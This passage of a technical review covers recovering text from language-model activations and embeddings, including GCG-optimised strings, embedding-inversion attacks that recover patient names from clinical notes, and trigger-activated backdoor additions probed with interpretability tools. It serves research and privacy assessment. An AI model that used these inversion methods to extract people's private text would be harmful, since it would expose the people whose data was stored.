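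On Gemma, Akar's method, which uses the squared distance, succeeded on 86.7% of prompts. An earlier method that aims for a set cosine with the steering vector succeeded on 53.3% when it used the same positions. Akar takes this as a sign that the cosine is the weaker goal. However, the methods also differ in that Akar's matches the whole steered activation rather than only the steering direction.

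### Optimised strings inside the model

A string optimised to behave like a natural prompt doesn't necessarily produce similar activations. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, used GCG to find strings that lead a model to the same continuations as a given prompt. They optimised for the model's output, so the activations could differ. For "Bob proudly showed them the picture he had just printed.", one search found a string that begins "Timothy telling None display colours page wipes Pete".

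Simple classifiers trained on the last-token activations at each layer could separate the optimised strings from the original prompts. They were highly accurate in many models of up to 3 billion parameters, even when they could use only a few coordinates. In two controls, they scored close to chance at separating natural prompts from other natural prompts and from random prompts. The result for random prompts is surprising if these were random tokens, which should be at least as easy to tell from natural text as optimised strings are.

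Melamed and colleagues also translated the activations at each layer into next-token predictions and compared them between the two kinds of prompt. In the instruction-tuned models, the predictions were similar in the early layers, differed in the middle layers and became similar again only in the last few. The final outputs still weren't identical. Each search could stop once the divergence fell to 5 nats, when a typical continuation is still about 150 times less likely after the optimised string than after the original prompt.

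The experiment doesn't directly show how strings that match an activation would behave. Their activations at the target layer are close to the original's by design. But a match at one layer and position doesn't directly constrain earlier layers or other positions, where the same kind of classifier might separate the strings. Nobody seems to have tried this with MAEM texts, which would be harder to separate because they read like ordinary prose.

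### Why a close match can differ in meaning

The search stops at the first good result it finds in a large tolerance set. The original text has a centred cosine of exactly 1, so a complete search would return it. Searches in practice end at 0.8 or 0.9, where many strings score equally well. This was observed for the solar-power passage, where the texts on solar electricity and offshore wind scored within 0.01 of each other. The size of the set is inferred from the rate at which web text gets closer and from the number of long strings.

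By definition, the score also counts only the best position in a text. De Schamphelaere and colleagues gave the MAEM the last-token activation of a prompt about the capital of the largest island nation by area. In seven of eight samples, it wrote a quiz question that named Indonesia, the correct country. The cosine peaked at the final "at" of each text, between 0.36 and 0.42, and was near zero at "Indonesia". They also tested a natural-language autoencoder, a model that describes an activation in words so that another model can rebuild it. Its descriptions suggested Australia or New Zealand and reached cosines between 0.24 and 0.45, so the score didn't distinguish a text with the right country from one with the wrong country. This is a single prompt, and no experiment has measured how often the best-position rule causes such a mismatch. One could test this by comparing texts optimised at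 their last token with texts optimised at any token.

The search doesn't fix the length of the text or its earlier activations. The 486 targets came from random positions between 16 and 511 in longer passages, while the MAEM could write at most 64 tokens. For about nine in ten targets, the original text up to that point was too long for the MAEM to reproduce, so any text it wrote had to be a different string. The high scores suggest that a short text can reproduce most of an activation that formed over hundreds of tokens. De Schamphelaere and colleagues don't break the scores down by position, so it is unknown whether the MAEM writes more faithful text for targets early in a passage.

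Properties that many texts share can also dominate the distance, even after centring, because texts with the same last word, grammar or topic still have much in common. The share of all directions in n dimensions that lie within an angle θ of a given direction is at most about (sin θ)ⁿ⁻¹. For a cosine of 0.87 in 5,120 dimensions, that is less than 1 in 10^1,500. Even a vocabulary of a million tokens allows only 10^384 strings of 64 tokens, so if activations pointed in random directions, no other string would come that close. Matches exist because texts with similar features have similar activations, so a string can score well by sharing the most prominent features, and the detail that a reader cares about may contribute very little.

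The last word seems to be one of these features, since EPO's strings scored up to 0.54 with little else in common with the source. Melamed and colleagues found similar evidence. When they removed one token at a time from a prompt, a single token usually mattered far more than the rest, and it was often the final punctuation mark. But no one has measured how much the last word, the grammar and the topic each contribute to the centred cosine. This could be measured using pairs of passages that share one of these and differ in the others.

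A detail missing from the MAEM's text may also be missing from the activation, but in one example the activation probably contained it. The prompt asks for the ocean on the coast of the country where Carnival is most famously celebrated, which is Brazil. In seven of eight samples, the MAEM wrote a similar question about Jamaica. The natural-language autoencoder named Brazil in all eight of its descriptions of the same activation, and the closest passage in the web corpus was about Brazil's coastline. However, the autoencoder could have guessed Brazil from a hint of Carnival and an ocean, since researchers dispute how much such descriptions draw on the describing model's own knowledge.

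## What counts as a successful recovery

One of the closest texts that De Schamphelaere and colleagues' system wrote for a passage on the 2008–2009 financial crisis was about the 2020 recession. That text is an error if the goal is to learn what a user typed, but it may be informative if the goal is to learn what the activation represents. Researchers judge recovered strings by at least six criteria, and the same string often meets some and fails others.

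### Six criteria

An exact match has every token of the original in the right order. Many papers relax this rule. *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* (2023) removes punctuation before comparing the texts, and *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) ignores capitalization and strips white space. Exact-match rates from two papers are comparable only if both use the same rule.

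Token accuracy is the share of positions with the right token. One inserted word can lower it sharply, because every later token shifts by one position. Token F1 counts the tokens that two texts have in common, and *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) uses it to measure how many keywords a method recovers regardless of order. For example, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get a perfect token F1.

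Słowikowski and Majewski measure character similarity with a standard Python routine that divides twice the number of matching characters by the combined length of the two texts. Researchers usually measure similarity of meaning with another model. BERTScore, for example, compares the vectors that a language model assigns to the words of each text in context.

Activation distance is the only one of the six criteria that a searcher can always compute, since the others require the original text or the model's predictions for it. The sixth criterion is whether the model makes the same predictions after both strings, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its next-token probabilities after each. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

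### An illustration

Suppose the original prompt is "the patient is allergic to penicillin" and a search returns the four strings below. The example and the numbers in the last two columns are invented. The other columns follow from the strings, counting each word as one token. Distances are fractions of the length of the target activation.

| Recovered string | Exact match | Exact, ignoring case | Tokens right | Character similarity | Same meaning | Activation distance | Change in predictions (nats) |
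|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the patient is allergic to aspirin | no | no | 5 of 6 | 0.87 | no | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| The Patient Is Allergic To Penicillin | no | yes | 0 of 6 | 0.84 | yes | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| this patient reacts badly to penicillin | no | no | 3 of 6 | 0.76 | roughly | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| }} ## }} %% ## penicillin | no | no | 1 of 6 | 0.48 | no | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The row of symbols scores best on activation distance. The string with the wrong drug, an error that could harm the patient, scores best on token accuracy, character similarity and sameness of predictions. The string in title case contains the right information but has no correct tokens, and it passes only if the comparison ignores case. All four strings fail under the strict rule.

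### Disagreements in real results

Researchers have worked longer on a closely related problem: recovering a text from its embedding, the single vector that a search engine uses to represent it. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained one model to guess the text and another to correct the guess repeatedly, using the difference between the guess's embedding and the target. They ran up to 50 rounds of correction, sometimes with a beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at once.

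| Text length and embedding model | Search | Exact match | Token F1 | Cosine with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens, GTR-base | 50 rounds | 40.6% | 97 | 0.99 |
| 32 tokens, GTR-base | 50 rounds with beam search | 92.0% | 99 | 0.99 |
| About 32 tokens, OpenAI | 50 rounds with beam search | 60.9% | 96 | 0.99 |
| About 81 tokens, OpenAI | 50 rounds with beam search | 8.0% | 84 | 0.99 |
| About 81 tokens, OpenAI | 20 rounds | 3.2% | 78 | 0.99 |

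Results with a cosine similarity of 0.99 had exact-match rates from 3% to 92%. Rounding hides some of the variation in cosine, since values from 0.985 to 0.995 are all reported as 0.99. Over that range, the distance between two vectors of equal length falls from 17% of their length to 10%.

One example shows how much the text can change within that range. The original sentence is about Nabo Gass, a German artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The second guess gave his birthday as 18 August and his birthplace as Egeland, while the third got every fact right and lacked only a comma. Both guesses had a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the original, and an exact-match test rejects both.

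Morris and colleagues also tested 32-token clinical notes in which invented names replaced the patients' real ones. They recovered 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names. They got one name slightly wrong, recovering "Rhona Arntson" as "Rhona Arpson".

Elaasar and Lopes applied the same method to newer embedding models, with 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the method exactly recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 14.4% of Wikipedia passages. These rates are hard to compare with the earlier ones because Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and no beam search. BERTScore was above 87 out of 100 for every model and every kind of prose, even where exact match was 8%. Elaasar and Lopes caution that BERTScore doesn't measure whether names or numbers were recovered. They did not score reconstructions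 from shuffled embeddings, so it is unclear how high an unrelated text would score.

The criteria can also rank the same results in opposite orders. For Mistral's embedding model, exact match was higher on paraphrased instructions than on Wikipedia passages (12.6% against 9.9%), but BLEU, which compares short runs of consecutive words, was lower (13.8 against 30.4).

### When only the original counts

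Investigators in a privacy or forensic case want to know what a particular person wrote. The injectivity theorem supports treating this as a question with one answer. A nearly correct recovery is a false statement about that person, and it can be worse than an obvious failure because a fluent sentence with the wrong surname doesn't look wrong.

Approximate scores such as token accuracy are a poor test of successful recovery because they weight all tokens equally. If a method recovers a 32-token note except for one token of a name, its token accuracy is 97%, but the recovered note names someone else. The rare tokens that an investigator needs most contribute least to the average because there are so few of them.

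A low exact-match rate doesn't show that the text is safe. In the clinical notes, 74% of the recoveries weren't exact matches, yet the attack still recovered most of the names. To measure how much it exposes, a company that stores activations would need to count the recovered names, dates, numbers and diagnoses separately.

A high exact-match rate also doesn't prove that all the information came from the vector. The models that write the guesses can predict a lot of ordinary text without it, and Elaasar and Lopes suggest that repetitive phrasing such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made health questions easier to recover. Running the same attack on a blank or shuffled vector would show how much a method can guess without the information in the original vector.

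An investigator also has no original text to compare with, so someone must first show that a small enough distance implies the right text. In Słowikowski and Majewski's tests with an activation at every position, a large remaining distance reliably indicated the wrong tokens. When only one vector is available, a rounded cosine similarity of 0.99 is not enough, as the two guesses about Nabo Gass show.

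### When the whole set is the answer

Exact recovery can be uninformative for interpretability. If every activation after every layer belongs to exactly one prompt, recovery gives the same prompt at all layers and reveals nothing about what the model has computed. In Huang and colleagues' letter-counting model, changes in the tolerance set showed when the model had computed the count.

On this view, the result of a search is the whole tolerance set. If a search returns texts about both the 2008–2009 crisis and the 2020 recession, then at that tolerance the activation indicates a severe market shock but not which one.

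This approach also works when there is no original text to recover, and so no exact match to measure. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built steering vectors for 334 concepts and had their system write eight texts for each vector. A language model that saw only the texts picked the right concept out of ten in 95.8% of cases. It did so in 61.4% of cases when given eight passages from a corpus search, and in 19.5% when given texts from an untrained copy of the model.

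The main objection is that the answer depends on the chosen tolerance. Let C(ε) be the set of features shared by every string within the tolerance ε. A larger tolerance can only admit more strings, so shared features can only disappear:

if ε₁ < ε₂, then C(ε₂) ⊆ C(ε₁)

In the penicillin illustration, only the original string fits within a tolerance of 0.1, so the entire sentence can be recovered from the activation. At 0.25, the row of symbols also fits, and the two strings share only their last word. At 0.4, the aspirin string fits too, and the three strings have in common only that they end with the name of a drug. The result also depends on which strings are considered. If the researcher allows only ordinary prose, the strings that fit at 0.4 all contain "the patient is allergic to" followed by the name of a drug, which is far more informative.

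Researchers can treat the tolerance ε as part of the answer and report results at several values. This works well because every string accepted at one tolerance is also accepted at any larger one. It helps less with the choice of distance, since Euclidean distance and cosine can rank the same strings differently. Changing the measure may produce a set that neither contains the old one nor lies inside it.

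Researchers also see only a sample of the set. Texts in a sample can share a feature by chance, or because the system that wrote them prefers certain topics, so a sample tends to overstate what the activation conveys. A loose tolerance understates it, because it can hide details that the activation does convey.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained small additions to Qwen3.6-27B that produce a fixed phrase after a hidden trigger. Each addition reads the model's activation along a single direction. When the trigger was a theme such as Norway or the violin, 69% of the texts written for that direction named it, using whichever sign of the direction worked better. When the trigger was a three-digit code, none of the texts named it. Yet the additions trained on codes responded to 95.3% of new prompts with the right code and 0.1% of prompts with other codes. The direction almost certainly helps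 to distinguish codes, so a detail's absence from the texts doesn't show that the model lacks it.

### Why closeness in distance and in predictions can differ

Bell's approximation, ½ δᵀFδ, shows roughly how much the change in prediction can vary for the same Euclidean distance. Suppose the sensitivity F is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. Moving the activation a distance of 0.1 in the first direction changes the prediction by 0.5 nats, while moving it the same distance in the second changes the prediction by 0.00005 nats.

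Another reason is that a single vector in the middle of the network doesn't determine the prediction. Later layers also use the vectors at earlier positions, so two strings could have matching activations at the last position after layer 42 and still lead to different next tokens.

Bell edited the last-token state halfway through each model to test how much predictions depend on the 128 directions to which they are most sensitive. One edit removed those directions and kept the rest, and the other kept only those directions. The table gives the median change in the next-token prediction, in nats.

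| Model | Most sensitive 128 removed | Only the most sensitive 128 kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.065 | 5.29 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.201 | 10.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.058 | 8.85 |
| GPT-2 small | 5.85 | 2.97 |

In the three larger models, deleting the 128 supposedly most important directions did almost no harm. Under the approximation, this should do a lot of harm, but the approximation holds only for small changes, and deleting 128 directions can be a large one. Bell concludes that these models store most of the information they use to predict outside the directions in which a small change matters most. By contrast, in GPT-2 small, deleting the 128 directions did more damage than keeping only them.

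Bell may also have failed to identify the right directions in the larger models, since it estimated them from only 200 prompts. Directions estimated from one set of 200 accounted for 5–7% of the sensitivity measured on another set, and 128 random directions would account for about 3%. Removing a nearly arbitrary 128 of Mistral's 4,096 directions might well have little effect, and keeping only 128, whichever they were, would ruin most predictions. Comparing the result with the effect of removing 128 random directions would help distinguish these explanations.

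Bell also combined parts of the activations of two prompts in Mistral, using 25 pairs. Replacing the 128-direction part of prompt A's activation with prompt B's left A's most likely next token unchanged in 96% of pairs. Replacing the part in the other 3,968 directions instead moved the prediction most of the way to B's, though the top token matched B's in only 52% of pairs. Those 3,968 directions also account for nearly all of the distance between prompts, so in this experiment larger distances mostly went with larger changes in the prediction.

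The noise experiments are clearer evidence that the two can differ, because attackers still identified prompts after the noise had ruined the predictions. For Mistral, Bell estimates that predictions worsen by 2 nats at σ ≈ 0.2, and that the attacker's success falls to half only at σ ≈ 1.5. The first figure may be too low. The measured loss was about 0.11 nats at σ = 0.1, and if it rose with the square of σ, it would reach 2 nats at about σ = 0.4. Both 0.2 and 0.4 are well below 1.5.

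### Similar predictions from different texts

Similar predictions are also a poor sign that two prompts mean the same thing. Bell made 49 small edits to prompts for GPT-2 small and measured how much its predictions changed. Changing the words to title case changed the predictions by 2.88 nats on average, replacing a word with a synonym by 0.36, replacing one with its opposite by 0.21, and changing a number by 0.03. Each group contains only two to eight edits, so the exact order is uncertain, but a criterion based on predictions would clearly accept some wrong numbers and reject some harmless changes of case.

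Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for different strings with the same effect. They took 100 answers that the chat model Vicuna-7B had given to a prompt and used GCG to find a string that made those answers as likely as possible. One prompt asked for an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI. GPT-4, given only the answers, guessed that the prompt was "What are some issues that might be caused by the use of AI?" Measured over whole answers, this paraphrase differed from the original by 14.0 nats, while a garbled string found by GCG, containing "problem" and "To use zou AI", differed by only 4.3.

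Across 100 prompts, GCG searches that started from GPT-4's guess produced a closer match than the guess itself 92% of the time, compared with 54% for searches that started from arbitrary tokens. The guess was therefore a useful starting point. Many of the garbled strings also worked on other models. GPT-4 gave its top rating to 75 of 100 answers from Gemini Pro and 36 of 100 from Claude 3 Haiku. The printed examples keep important words from the original, which probably helps other models interpret the request.

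Later work suggests that matching outputs rarely identifies a prompt. Melamed, McCabe and Huang found in 2025 that strings with matching outputs produce different activations from the original prompts in the middle layers. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) reports an exhaustive check on small networks that predict sequences of zeros and ones. Many prompts had almost the same KL divergence as the best one, and the number of near-ties grew with the maximum prompt length.

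### A procedure for reporting a recovery

Different studies have taken separate precautions against these problems, and researchers could combine them into one procedure for a search against a single activation:

1. **State the set-up.** Give the model, layer, position, number format and distance measure, the average used for centring, and the search budget. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), an attempt to reproduce the results of Morris and colleagues, describes missing sample sizes, settings and scripts for most experiments.
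2. **Measure the noise floor.** Use prompts with known text, and cover every numerical condition that may differ between the target and the search.
3. **Check that the true prompt passes.** Put the known text through the whole pipeline as a candidate. If its distance is well above the noise floor, the set-up has an error, and a failed search would mean nothing.
4. **Find the best wrong candidate.** Use the strongest available search and exclude the original. Add copies of the original with one name, digit or punctuation mark changed, because random wrong texts are too easy to reject.
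5. **Set the tolerance between the two distances, using the known prompts.** Do this before searching for the unknown one. If the best wrong candidate lies within the noise floor, the activation can't identify the prompt at that precision, and the report should say so.
6. **Repeat the search from several starts.** Morris and colleagues started from random tokens, from the word "the" repeated 32 times, from an unrelated sentence and from their model's own guess. Exact match was between 49.8% and 52.0% each time, which suggests that the starting text mattered little.
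7. **Report every distinct string within the tolerance.** Give each one's distance and how often the search found it. On the known prompts, also report exact match, the recovery of names and numbers, and the result of running the method on a blank or shuffled activation.

A better search might find a wrong string closer than the one in step 4, so the tolerance should be nearer to the noise floor than to that string's distance. If no string falls within the tolerance, the search has failed, and the closest text found is only a clue to the content.

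A rough calculation suggests that such a tolerance would be easy to set for the activations that De Schamphelaere and colleagues inverted. A text with a centred cosine of 0.92, the highest among the examples described earlier, is at least 39% of the target's centred length away from the target, whatever the length of its own activation. The noise in bf16 is probably below 1% of the full length, so it would be under 10% of the centred length even if centring removed nine-tenths of the full length. A tolerance of 15% of the centred length would then accept the true prompt and reject that text. In an interpretability study, the text would still belong in the report, listed with its distance as a member of a wider tolerance set.
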